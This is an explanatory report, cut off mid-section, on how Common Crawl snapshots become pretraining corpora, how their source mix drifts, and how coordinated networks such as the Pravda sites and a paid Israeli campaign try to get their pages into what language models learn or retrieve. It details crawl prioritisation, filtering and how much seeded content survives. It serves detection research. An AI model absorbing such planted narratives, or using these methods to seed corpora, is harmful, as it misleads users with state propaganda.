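# Detecting slow, coordinated changes in the web text used to train language models

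## How does the web become training data, and what does a shift in its composition mean?

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. In this stage it learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of which comes from the public web. Programs called crawlers fetch pages by the billion, and other programs clean and select them because there is far too much text for people to review by hand. The web changes between crawls, so a 2026 corpus draws on different sites, in different proportions, from a 2022 corpus. Most of this change is ordinary, but some may be deliberate, because a government or company that wants its version of events in future models has a reason to fill the web with pages that carry it.

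### Where the pages come from

Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit, fetches most of the web pages used in openly documented corpora. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, after leaving Google, to give researchers and small firms web data that only a search engine could then collect. Roughly once a month it releases a crawl snapshot, an archive of pages from one dated pass over part of the web. The November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages.

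Common Crawl's role in AI grew later. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The archive supplied more than 80% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built the first ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which reports on a 2025 investigation by The Atlantic, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have trained on the archive. Common Crawl rejected the investigation's charge that it had lied to publishers (PPC Land, *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*).

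The large laboratories also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and do not disclose those crawls or the corpora they build from them. Baack found no information on the training data for GPT-4 or Llama 2. Common Crawl is therefore the part of the supply that outsiders can inspect, and they can only infer whether what they find there also holds for a closed laboratory's corpus.

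Each Common Crawl snapshot is a selective sample of the web. Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses (about 25 billion in August 2023, according to Baack) and ranks sites by harmonic centrality. A site's score is the sum, over all other sites, of one divided by the number of link steps from the other site to it. Sites that many others link to, directly or through a few steps, score high, and the crawler fetches more of their pages. About half the addresses in each snapshot also appeared in earlier snapshots. The crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change, as Common Crawl (2026) explained in a July post on measuring coverage, so a page missing from one month's archive may still be online and unaltered. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), all Common Crawl engineers, point out that no later filter can recover a page that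 no crawler ever fetched.

### From snapshot to corpus

Curation is everything done to crawled pages before pretraining. The fullest public record of it is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. An article on a regional newspaper's site, for example, would start out as one of 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024.

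**Text extraction.** The archive stores each page's code, including its menus and layout, so a program has to extract the article. Common Crawl also supplies ready-made plain text, but many builders avoid it. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish model, used the raw pages because the ready-made text still contained menu text.

**Rules and language.** A blocklist removes spam and adult sites. Further rules drop pages that are too short or too long, or that contain too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases. A small classifier then identifies the language, and the Olmo 3 team kept only English. These steps cut the Olmo 3 pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. If the article were in Ukrainian, it would be dropped here, though it could still enter a multilingual corpus. *FineWeb2* (2025), which draws on almost 100 snapshots, classified about 40% of documents as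 English and used the other 60% as raw material for every other language. None of the filtering rules checks whether an article is true, and only the blocklist depends on who published it.

**Removal of duplicates.** The Olmo 3 team deleted exact copies, which left 12.8 billion documents, and then near-copies, which left 9.8 billion. A last pass removed long passages that recurred across documents and left 9.7 billion. Near-copies are typically the same article on several sites with a different header or footer. The team kept the version with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies, and that version may not be the original newspaper's. The Turkish team compared each month's new snapshot with the corpus it had already built, which favours the copy that arrived first. The same text can therefore be attributed to different sites in the two corpora.

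**Quality scoring.** One classifier sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, and another gave each page a quality score. The team had trained the quality classifier to score text resembling chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations higher than a general sample of web pages, so the score is only loosely related to reliability.

Finally, the team set sampling weights, which determine how much of each topic to use. They trained many very small models on different mixtures, measured which did best on test tasks, and shifted the web text heavily towards science, mathematics and software. Within a topic, the best-scoring pages could be included up to seven times and the worst left out. In one example from the report, the bottom 40% is removed and the top 5% appears seven times.

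About 3.15 billion distinct web documents reached the final mix, roughly one in eighty of those at the start. They supplied 76.1% of its 5.93 trillion tokens, and academic papers and code made up most of the rest. Other pipelines use different filters and thresholds, but *FLUX* (2026), which describes a competing pipeline, calls their core design largely homogeneous. The Olmo 3 pipeline is therefore a fair guide to how open corpora are built.

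### The source mix and its drift

The source mix is the share of a corpus that comes from each site, or from each group of sites, language or kind of publisher. If source *i* contributes *n*ᵢ pages, its share is

*p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

and the shares of all *k* sources add up to one. The same formula works with tokens in place of pages, though the numbers will differ, since some sites publish much longer pages than others.

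Because the shares sum to one, a change in one share must change at least one other. For example, if a group of propaganda sites has 10 pages in a snapshot of 1,000, its share is 1%. If newspapers with 200 pages withdraw, those 10 pages make up 1.25% of the remaining 800, so the group's share grows by a quarter without its operator publishing anything.

Drift is a change in the source mix that continues over several snapshots, whatever its cause. The way a corpus is built affects how much of that drift reaches a trained model. A corpus like Olmo 3's pools more than a decade of crawls, which dilutes recent text, while a rule that keeps the latest copy of a text favors recent snapshots. Curation can also change the mix when there is no drift. In Olmo 3's pool, weighting reduced Common Crawl's share of tokens from about 87% to 76%.

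### Four reasons why the mix moves

The web itself changes as sites open and close and people change how they make pages. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024) compared three snapshots from before ChatGPT (2019, 2020 and 2021) with one from after (2023) to test whether web addresses were getting longer, and also found signs of a move from human authoring to automatic page generation.

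A shift in the data can come from a change in the crawler. Common Crawl's *Errata*, a public list of known faults, includes a configuration mistake that blocked a number of two-level country domains (.co.uk is an example of the type) from September 2022 to October 2023. Anyone comparing snapshots across those dates would see sites disappear and return even though nothing had happened to them. In March 2025, Common Crawl raised the size at which it cuts off a page from 1 to 5 mebibytes, so very long documents can now contribute more text.

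*Publishers changed who may crawl them.* A site's robots.txt file lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl complies. Its chief technology officer, Greg Lindahl, confirmed in *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl* (2025), a mailing-list thread, that the crawler skips sites that block it and that publishers who send legal letters also drop out. *terms.txt* (2026) summarises an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 domains behind three widely used corpora. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5% overall, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained domains.

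Reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared news sites that a rating organisation classed as reputable with sites it classed as sources of misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023. Popularity may explain part of the gap, since well-known sites have more staff to maintain these files. Whatever the reason, when reputable publishers leave, every remaining source makes up a larger share of the text, as in the invented snapshot.

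*Someone published in order to be crawled.* Much of this publishing is open and legitimate. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) presents a free Common Crawl guide for marketers who want their sites in training data. Its slogan is "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." Marketers also track the link scores that set crawl priority. Common Crawl (2026) described one consultant's tool that covers about 18 million domains, and suggested that one link from a well-connected site may raise a score more than dozens from isolated sites.

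People can also use these methods covertly. A content farm mass-produces cheap articles, now mostly with AI. A state-linked mirror republishes or translates state media, or state-approved text, under another name or address. The standard example is the Pravda network, a large group of sites that spread pro-Kremlin news in many languages.

All four causes can produce the same curve in the source mix. Telling them apart requires other records, some of which exist. For example, Common Crawl archives the robots.txt files it finds, and *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) used them to reconstruct which sites had blocked which crawlers since January 2023.

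### Slow and coordinated

Drift is slow when each change from one snapshot to the next lies within normal variation, even though the changes add up to a large one. Common Crawl's domain totals are an example. Vaughan (2025), in *July 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, reported pages from 39 million registered domains. Similarly titled notes for later months list 38.5 million for October 2025, 36.8 million for November, 37.1 million for February 2026, 35.4 million for April, 33.9 million for May and 33.6 million for June. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 33.1 million. The total fell by less than 5% in every interval but one, when it rose slightly, yet it fell 15% over the thirteen months, a decline that a reader who compared each note only with the previous one could easily have missed. These figures count domains, not shares of text, and they don't show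 what caused the decline.

A coordinated network is a set of sites that appear separate but are run or supplied by one operator, or by several acting together.

Slowness and coordination don't imply each other. Bans on AI crawlers spread among reputable news sites over well more than a year, as many publishers edited their own files without central direction. An operator who puts two hundred cloned sites online in one week makes a coordinated change quickly. Common Crawl's faulty exclusion list caused a sudden change without any campaign. A network that adds a few sites a month is hard to detect, because a test for sudden jumps will miss it and a test for gradual growth will also flag many innocent sites.

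### Learned in training or looked up

Web pages can also reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval, in which the system looks up pages while answering and works from what it finds. Common Crawl's advice to site owners distinguishes retrieval from training, and many sites treat the two differently. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* reports that 9.5% of sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, while about 6% barred crawlers that fetch pages for AI search or at a user's request. The internet services company Cloudflare now offers a robots.txt line with separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). So when a chatbot cites a propaganda site, the citation is evidence that retrieval reached the site, but it doesn't show whether the model learned anything from that site in pretraining.

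The remedies also differ. A company that finds a bad source in its retrieval system can block the domain, and later answers won't draw on it. After pretraining, there is no stored page to delete, because whatever the model learned from the source is spread across billions of numerical weights. The sure way to undo it is to retrain the model without the source. *Olmo 3* reports that developing the base model took over 90% of the project's total computing. At the speed reported for the larger of its two models, one pass over 5.5 trillion tokens would take roughly 780,000 hours of processor time, and Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial systems. It is therefore attractive to check a corpus before pretraining starts, when a source can still be removed by deleting pages from an archive.

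## How much do successive crawls differ when nobody is manipulating them?

Successive snapshots differ a great deal even when nobody interferes with them. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) lists 2.16 billion pages and 783 million addresses that the crawler had never visited before, equal to about 36% of the page count. In June 2026, Common Crawl reported 2.10 billion pages and 479 million new addresses, or about 23%. Anyone who checks a corpus for a campaign before pretraining has to distinguish it from this ordinary turnover, so they need to know how large the turnover normally is and where it comes from.

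### How Common Crawl chooses pages

The links in one of Common Crawl's monthly crawls lead to more than 25 billion different addresses, roughly ten times as many as the crawler can fetch. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of lecture slides by one of the organisation's engineers, explains how the organisation chooses which addresses to fetch.

Common Crawl first ranks sites by harmonic centrality. Every other site adds to a site's score one divided by the number of links in the shortest path from it to that site. Suppose a new site has one link, from a hub that 1,000 other sites link to directly. The hub adds 1 and each of the 1,000 adds ½, so the new site scores 501. Links from fifty sites that nobody links to would give it only 50. Common Crawl has used this measure to guide its crawler since 2017, and Nagel described it as more robust against link spam than PageRank, the measure Google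 built its search engine on.

The rank then limits how many addresses a domain can contribute. Under the 2022 limits, a top-ranked domain could contribute up to 35 million, with no more than 150,000 from any one host. A host is a full name such as sport.example.com, and a single domain such as example.com can have many hosts. A domain ranked below 64 million, or one the crawler had never seen, could contribute up to 1,000 addresses. Two hundred new domains could therefore supply at most 200,000 pages, about 0.01% of a snapshot of today's size.

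The crawler samples pages within these budgets. Its candidates in 2023 included about 4 billion links from the previous crawl, 1.5 billion from a quick pass outwards from 40 million home pages, and 4 billion from sitemaps, the files in which sites list their own pages. The final list held about 4 billion addresses, of which the crawler fetched about 3 billion. The rest failed because the page had gone, a robots.txt file blocked the visit, the network broke down, or one of the cheap machines that Common Crawl rents in Virginia stopped working. A page can therefore drop out of a snapshot while it is still online.

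The crawler also waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, which caps any host at about 242,000 requests in a 14-day crawl. Common Crawl warns users of its statistics that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, partly because of this limit. The best-known publishers have a smaller share of the archive than their size or readership would suggest, even before any of them opts out of crawling.

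Common Crawl also chooses how often to fetch known pages again, and it has changed this sharply. According to Common Crawl, about 56% of the addresses in its April 2017 snapshot had also been in the March one. The overlap with the previous month was about 18% in July (Common Crawl, 2017) and about 3% in October (Sebastian, 2017). Common Crawl was adding hundreds of millions of new addresses to each crawl to widen its coverage, so the drop doesn't mean that the web had replaced itself in six months. In its note for January 2018, it presented a further fall in overlap as an improvement.

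In the mailing-list thread *Mixture of questions* (Stegrell, 2023), Nagel said that the crawler's database of candidate addresses was not public, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the full pool from which the crawler drew its sample. Common Crawl does publish its failed requests, so a researcher can often distinguish a dead page from one that the crawler never tried.

### An urn model of turnover

Because each snapshot is a sample from a changing population, some turnover is inevitable. Paris and colleagues calculate how much in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, using an urn that holds the *N* addresses the crawler could in principle fetch. In each round, the crawler draws a fraction *c* of them at random, called the coverage. Then a fraction 1 − α of the urn's addresses disappears, where α is the survival rate, and the same number of new ones replaces them, so *N* stays constant.

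Take any address in one snapshot. The chance that it still exists Δt rounds later is α multiplied by itself Δt times. If it does exist, the chance that the crawler draws it again is *c*. The share of the first snapshot that reappears in the later one is therefore

*g*(Δt) = *c* α^Δt

The formula gives *c* rather than 1 when the delay is zero, because two crawls on the same day would still draw different samples. The logarithm of the overlap falls on a straight line when plotted against the delay. The line's height at zero delay gives the coverage and its slope gives the survival rate, so an archive's own records are enough to estimate both.

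*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) compares 15 crawls of German university sites from 2013 to 2021. It fits a line to the logarithm of the overlap between crawls against the time separating them, and the line accounts for 95% of the variation. The fit implies that each crawl captured about 46% of the pages within its reach and that about 27% of addresses disappeared each year, so half would be gone after about 2.2 years. The method assumes that each crawl samples the pages within its reach roughly uniformly, which no real crawler does.

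The same two numbers also determine how fast the count of distinct addresses grows as snapshots accumulate. Let ρ(t) be the fraction of the urn that earlier crawls have already seen when round *t* begins, starting from ρ(0) = 0. Each crawl adds a fraction *c* of the unseen addresses to the seen ones, and a fraction α of the total survives into the next round:

ρ(t) = α [ρ(t−1) + *c* (1 − ρ(t−1))]

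The share of each snapshot that is new is 1 − ρ(t). For example, if *c* is 0.6 and α is 0.9, 46% of the second snapshot is new, 27% of the third and 20% of the fourth. The share settles at (1 − α)/(1 − α + α*c*), here about 16%, and stays there as long as the web keeps replacing its pages. An undisturbed crawl therefore produces a steady supply of never-seen addresses.

### Why one uniform population does not fit

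The overlaps and the count of distinct addresses should give the same values of *c* and α if the urn is uniform. Paris and colleagues tested this on 51 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2025, counting registered domains instead of single pages. The overlaps gave higher values for both coverage and survival than the count did. Domains that return month after month account for most of the overlap, while short-lived domains account for most of the new ones counted, so a single average describes neither group.

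The simplest repair splits the urn in two. A fraction κ forms a core of domains that never disappear and that the crawler always fetches. The rest form a shell with its own coverage and survival rate. The overlap becomes

*g*(Δt) = κ + (1 − κ) *c* α^Δt

and no longer falls towards zero as the gap grows. It levels off at κ. With this change, the overlaps and the count both gave a κ of about 0.4 for domains.

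Suppose such a core has κ = 0.4, and the shell has a coverage of 0.6 and a survival rate of 0.9 per crawl. The overlap is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 72%, after one crawl, about 50% after twelve, and about 41% after thirty-six. A researcher who fitted the one-population formula to the first two overlaps would match them exactly, but would predict 44% after twelve crawls and 15% after thirty-six. On finding 41% after three years, the researcher might mistake the model's error for evidence that something was holding old sites in place.

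The two-part formula also understates the overlap between crawls, because it uses the core's share of the urn where a direct count requires its share of the snapshot. If the urn in the example holds 1,000 domains, the crawler takes all 400 core domains and 60% of the 600 shell domains, so the snapshot holds 760 and the core makes up 53% of it. Of the 360 shell domains in the snapshot, 324 survive to the next round, and the crawler draws about 194 of them again. The overlap is therefore 594 out of 760, or 78%, where the formula gives 72%. After twelve crawls it is 61%, where the formula gives 50%. Paris and colleagues note that the snapshot share is larger than the urn share. They report a shell coverage of about 0.78 for Common Crawl's domains, and with that coverage, reading the 0.4 as the snapshot share would put the core at about 34% of the urn. The correction doesn't change the main finding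 that a large minority of domains persist while the rest come and go.

The size of the core depends heavily on what one counts. For single pages on the German university sites, the same two-part model put it at about 6%. A newspaper's domain can appear in every snapshot for years while most of its articles appear once. The reported overlap also depends on how it is calculated. Common Crawl publishes overlaps as Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared addresses by the number of addresses found in either snapshot. For two snapshots of equal size, a 72% overlap by the urn model's definition is a Jaccard similarity of 57%.

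Even the two-part model does not fit perfectly, because shell domains near the core return more often than those at the edge. Its survival rate is also measured from what the crawler collects. If a site goes missing for half a year and then returns, the model does not distinguish between a site that was down and one that the crawler didn't sample. More important for detecting a campaign, the model counts domains, not text. A domain that appears in two snapshots counts as unchanged even if it supplied 10 pages to one and 900 to the other.

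The model still helps in deciding what deserves attention. In the worked example, a direct count shows that between a fifth and a quarter of a snapshot's domains are missing from the next one, so a site appearing or disappearing in a single month is weak evidence of anything. Any newly registered site, innocent or not, starts in the shell, where arrivals and departures are routine.

### Twelve years of drift

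The urn model assumes that new pages resemble the ones they replace. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found that this did not hold in three widely used corpora built from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu (text from 2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). The corpora's builders used different filters, so a trend in all three is unlikely to come from any one team's choices.

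Thomas and colleagues grouped the documents by year and measured several properties of each year's text. The median document grew longer, and text became easier to compress, which usually means it is more repetitive or predictable. They also compared each year's mix of parts of speech with the 2013 mix, and did the same for topics, using the topic classifier from Olmo 3. To measure changes in meaning, they used a program that turns each document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the lists for each year and measured how far that average had moved from the 2013 one.

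All these distances grew almost every year. After a decade, the drift in meaning within a single corpus was about as large as the difference in 2013 between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, which were filtered by different teams. It was half as large as the difference between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline.

Many small, unrelated changes would carry the average further from its 2013 starting point, especially when a measure has thousands of dimensions, so a growing distance does not prove that one steady force caused it. The rise in length and compressibility is better evidence of a consistent direction. AI-generated pages may have sped up the recent part of the trend, but most of it began well before 2022.

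The filters' average scores, for educational value in FineWeb-Edu and for quality in DCLM-Baseline, stayed nearly constant throughout. A team that watched only those averages would have concluded that its data had hardly changed.

Drift on this scale does affect models trained on the text. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model (411 million parameters) on each year of each corpus and tested it on all the other years. Its error in predicting text, relative to that of a model trained on the test year, grew steadily with the gap between the years, and grew faster when the training text was older than the test text than when it was newer. The experiment measured prediction of general web text, so it doesn't show whether a model's answers on any particular subject changed.

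The mix of languages also changes between crawls. By Nagel's figures, Russian fell from 9.3% of Common Crawl's pages in 2018 to 5.9% in 2022, while Chinese rose from 5.0% to 6.9% by 2020 and then fell to 4.7% by 2022. These are large changes for anyone studying what models learn about Ukraine or Taiwan. A comparison of two snapshots that ignores them could conclude that a source has grown when it only makes up a larger share of a language that has shrunk.

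### Jumps that come from the crawler

The sharpest yearly change in all three corpora over twelve years came in 2017, when the number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. Thomas and colleagues connect this with a change announced in Common Crawl's *January 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017). The crawler had added every accessible page within two links of the million most popular domains on Alexa, a traffic ranking of the time. The timing fits, but in 2017 Common Crawl also began ranking sites by harmonic centrality and cut the overlap between crawls, so the Alexa list may not explain the whole increase.

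The faulty exclusion list of 2022 and 2023 had a narrower but politically sensitive effect. Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded* lists the affected address endings, which included .com.ua, .co.ua and .net.ua in Ukraine, .com.tw in Taiwan and .co.il in Israel, along with .co.uk, .com.br and others. The general Russian and Chinese endings, .ru and .cn, were not excluded. For thirteen months, beginning seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion, certain snapshots lacked a large part of the Ukrainian commercial web. Russian sites would have gained share on any subject that both countries' sites cover, and a monitor that tracked only shares would have shown a pattern much like an influence campaign's.

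The link graph used for the rankings can also change sharply. Common Crawl's graph for June to August 2025 contained 691 million hosts, and the one for September to November contained 236 million. The number of links between hosts nearly doubled, from 5.0 to 9.5 billion, while the number of registered domains in the snapshots fell by only a few per cent. Rankings have been much steadier. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, compared hosts' positions in graphs up to 15 months apart and found rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, those comparisons end in mid-2025, just before the graph shrank.

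Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, also ran simulations to isolate the effect of crawl policy. The simulated crawler could fetch only a tenth of about 3 million pages, which came from 532,628 hosts in the snapshot of February and March 2024. It covered 223 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk) when it took hosts in order of harmonic centrality, and 422 when it took them in random order. Both runs drew on the same pages, so the difference came from the fetching order alone.

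Centrality was also a poor guide to which pages corpus builders want. Crawling by centrality gathered between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as crawling at random, depending on which of ten quality classifiers scored them. A perfectly informed crawler would have gathered 4 to 8 times as many as crawling at random. A high score means that a classifier predicts the page will be useful for training, not that the page is accurate.

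The real crawl showed a similar mismatch. Across 5.7 million hosts, Ostendorff found almost no relation between how fully Common Crawl had fetched a host and how many of its pages passed a strict quality filter. Assuming that a host's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones, about 58 million high-scoring pages remained unfetched at addresses the crawler had already discovered. Hosts under .uk made up only 6.1% of hosts but 23% of this shortfall, perhaps partly because the exclusion of .co.uk had ended only about four months before this snapshot. Most of the shortfall was on hosts that a keyword classifier could not label. Among the hosts it could label, news outlets and scholarly repositories dominated.

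Ostendorff proposes instead to fetch about three pages from every host, score them, and then crawl the high-scoring hosts deeply. In simulation, this gathered up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. The method has not been tested in a live crawl, and Ostendorff warns that it could reduce the share of pages from languages and regions that the classifiers score poorly. If Common Crawl adopted it, under-crawled British news sites would probably gain share within a few snapshots, and other sources would lose it. An analyst who didn't know about the new method would see a striking change that no campaign had caused.

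### When reputable publishers leave

Publishers' decisions about crawlers change the mix in a more consistent direction. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues examined Internet Archive copies of robots.txt files from six dates for 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites that disallowed at least one AI crawler more than doubled in the first four months, to 50% in January 2024, then rose slowly to nearly 60% in May 2025. The share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period.

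Those figures include sites that bar only OpenAI's crawler, say, and still admit Common Crawl's. The numbers for Common Crawl's own crawler, CCBot, matter more for open corpora:

| Date | Reputable sites barring CCBot | Misinformation sites barring CCBot |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 40.6% | 0.8% |
| September 2024 | 42.9% | 1.1% |
| January 2025 | 47.9% | 2.8% |
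| May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |

Most of the change came in the first four months, when the reputable figure rose by 28 percentage points. Over the next sixteen months, it rose by about one point a month. Any monitor should detect the initial jump, but the slower rise is much easier to miss, even though both had the same cause.

When publishers who supply a fraction *w* of the pages leave and nothing else changes, every remaining source's share grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *w*). Suppose that in September 2023 reputable sites supplied 95% of the news pages in a snapshot and misinformation sites 5%, and that a site's size did not affect whether it left. The CCBot figures imply that by May 2025 the reputable group would supply 54% as many pages as before and the misinformation group 98% as many. The misinformation share of news would rise from 5% to 8.7% without any misinformation site publishing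 more pages. It would rise further if the largest publishers were the most likely to leave.

News is a small part of the web, so the effect on a whole snapshot would be far smaller. It would be strongest in a source's topic share (its share of the pages on one subject in one language) where news sites supply most of the text. Older snapshots also reduce the effect, because a corpus that pools many years may still contain the departed publishers' earlier pages.

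The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the site ratings come from one organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, and mostly cover English-language outlets. Some sites also refuse to serve a crawler even when their robots.txt file allows it. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, similar shares of reputable sites (24.8%) and misinformation sites (25.6%) appeared to refuse them. Under the name of an older Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The researchers did not run the test with CCBot, so we don't know how much outright refusal narrows the difference in Common Crawl's archive.

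Common Crawl corrected its exclusion list on 27 October 2023, in the middle of the four months when reputable publishers were blocking CCBot fastest. The correction allowed British newspapers on .co.uk addresses to return to the archive just as other publishers were leaving it. In a chart of all reputable news, these changes would partly cancel out, so a small net change would hide two large ones. Separating them requires dated records for each site, such as archived robots.txt files and the list of legal opt-out requests that Common Crawl has published since 2025.

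## How do coordinated networks reach a training corpus, and how much survives filtering?

A page from a coordinated network goes through the same crawling and curation as a page from a newspaper. Investigators have documented a few networks well enough to follow their pages through part of this process. They know a fair amount about which pages Common Crawl archived, but much less about which ones reached a finished corpus.

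### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report, *Portal Kombat* (2024), describes 193 sites. The largest group is 147 sites, some dating as far back as 2013, that carry mostly harmless local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41, created after the 2022 invasion, are aimed at Russian speakers in Ukrainian cities. The remaining five have "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their addresses and began publishing for readers in Western countries in June 2023.

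Technical evidence indicates that one operator runs the sites. The five Pravda sites shared a server address in Russia, page code, layout and outgoing links. The sites for Ukrainian cities sat on neighbouring server addresses and used the same browser icon. Software fills all the sites entirely with posts copied from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates them where needed. One French article rendered the name of Catherine Colonna, then foreign minister, as "the Column". The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in under three months, but in November 2023 they averaged only about 31,000 visits each.

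In the second part of its investigation, VIGINUM identified TigerWeb, a small web developer in Crimea, as the company that built and ran the sites. Old page footers carried TigerWeb's logo and its founder's email address. VIGINUM does not know who the client is. It notes similarities with Inforos, a group of sites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but treats a link as a hypothesis.

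The Pravda network kept growing after it was exposed. *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024), from the European fact-checking network EDMO, reported a significant expansion within weeks of the exposure. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, counted 97 distinct sites. By then the operator had moved most of them from separate domains to subdomains of news-pravda.com, so counting newly registered domains would have missed most of the growth.

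Estimates of the network's output are rough. The most quoted one, more than 3.6 million articles a year, comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours in early 2025, found an average of 213 per site, and scaled this up to all 97 sites and a full year. The Serbian-language site alone supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the same method gives about 2 million a year. But the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The project therefore considers its figure an underestimate.

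The estimate lost these qualifications as it spread. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) presented it as the number of articles published in 2024. According to PULSE-Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, put the 2024 rate at about 6,000 articles a day, which would be 2.2 million for the year. The institute found up to 23,000 a day by May 2025.

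### Is the network meant for language models?

The American Sunlight Project argued that the Pravda network is probably aimed at language models, and called the practice "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). It argued that the sites work poorly for people because they have no search function, their layouts break, and scrolling sometimes fails. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, and the median Telegram channel linked from the network had eight subscribers. Russian propagandists have spent heavily on reaching people elsewhere, so the researchers inferred that whoever runs this network wants automated readers. They also noted that the Pravda sites appeared a few months after ChatGPT.

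The network's history weakens this argument. VIGINUM found that the same developer registered 25 sites less than three minutes apart on one day in December 2013, and 30 within minutes in November 2018. Copying text automatically onto many cheap sites is therefore a much older method than ChatGPT, and one would expect it to produce poor pages with few visitors whatever its purpose. Other motives also fit. VIGINUM found a Pravda site at the top of Google's results for narrow queries about current events, which suggests an effort to reach people through search. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, said in *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) that the network aimed to reach a wider audience and get round sanctions on Russian media. The American Sunlight Project itself listed two further motives, saturating the web and making claims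 seem true through repetition, and said that all three could operate together.

By 2026 DFRLab was describing the network as "almost certainly" intended to shape language models' answers. Nobody has published an order, contract or internal message showing this intent. Investigators have established who built the sites and how they work, but have only inferred who the client is and what the purpose is.

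An Israeli campaign put its intention to influence chatbots in writing. In September 2025 Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered in the United States as an agent of Israel under a $6 million contract through the advertising group Havas (Sludge, *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*, 2025). Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, quoted the firm's promise of "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) later put the contract at $46.5 million. Parscale confirmed the use of front websites to influence chatbots and search results, and defended the work as transparent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*.

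The contract does not specify whether the sites should reach models through training or retrieval. The original agreement ended in December 2025, which was too soon for new pages to be crawled, pass through curation and appear in a released model, so retrieval was probably the more immediate target. Parscale's team has said it is "seeing success" but has given no data. The campaign was legally registered and came from a US ally, so a detection method that looks only for Russian or Chinese sources would miss it.

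### Doppelgänger, Glassbridge and content farms

Doppelgänger is a Russian operation best known for imitating the websites of real newspapers. It also ran its own site, RRN, which France publicly denounced in June 2023. VIGINUM later saw 304 automated accounts from this campaign share six Pravda articles on X. This is evidence of contact between the two operations, but six links aren't enough to show that the same people run both.

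Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public-relations firms and the hundreds of supposed local news sites they supply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Deindexes Chinese Propaganda Network* reported in November 2024 that Google had removed these sites from its search and news results. The removal does not affect other organisations' crawlers. Google said a link to the Chinese government was likely, and The Record quoted its reasons as consistent content, similar behaviour, connections between the firms and messages favourable to Beijing.

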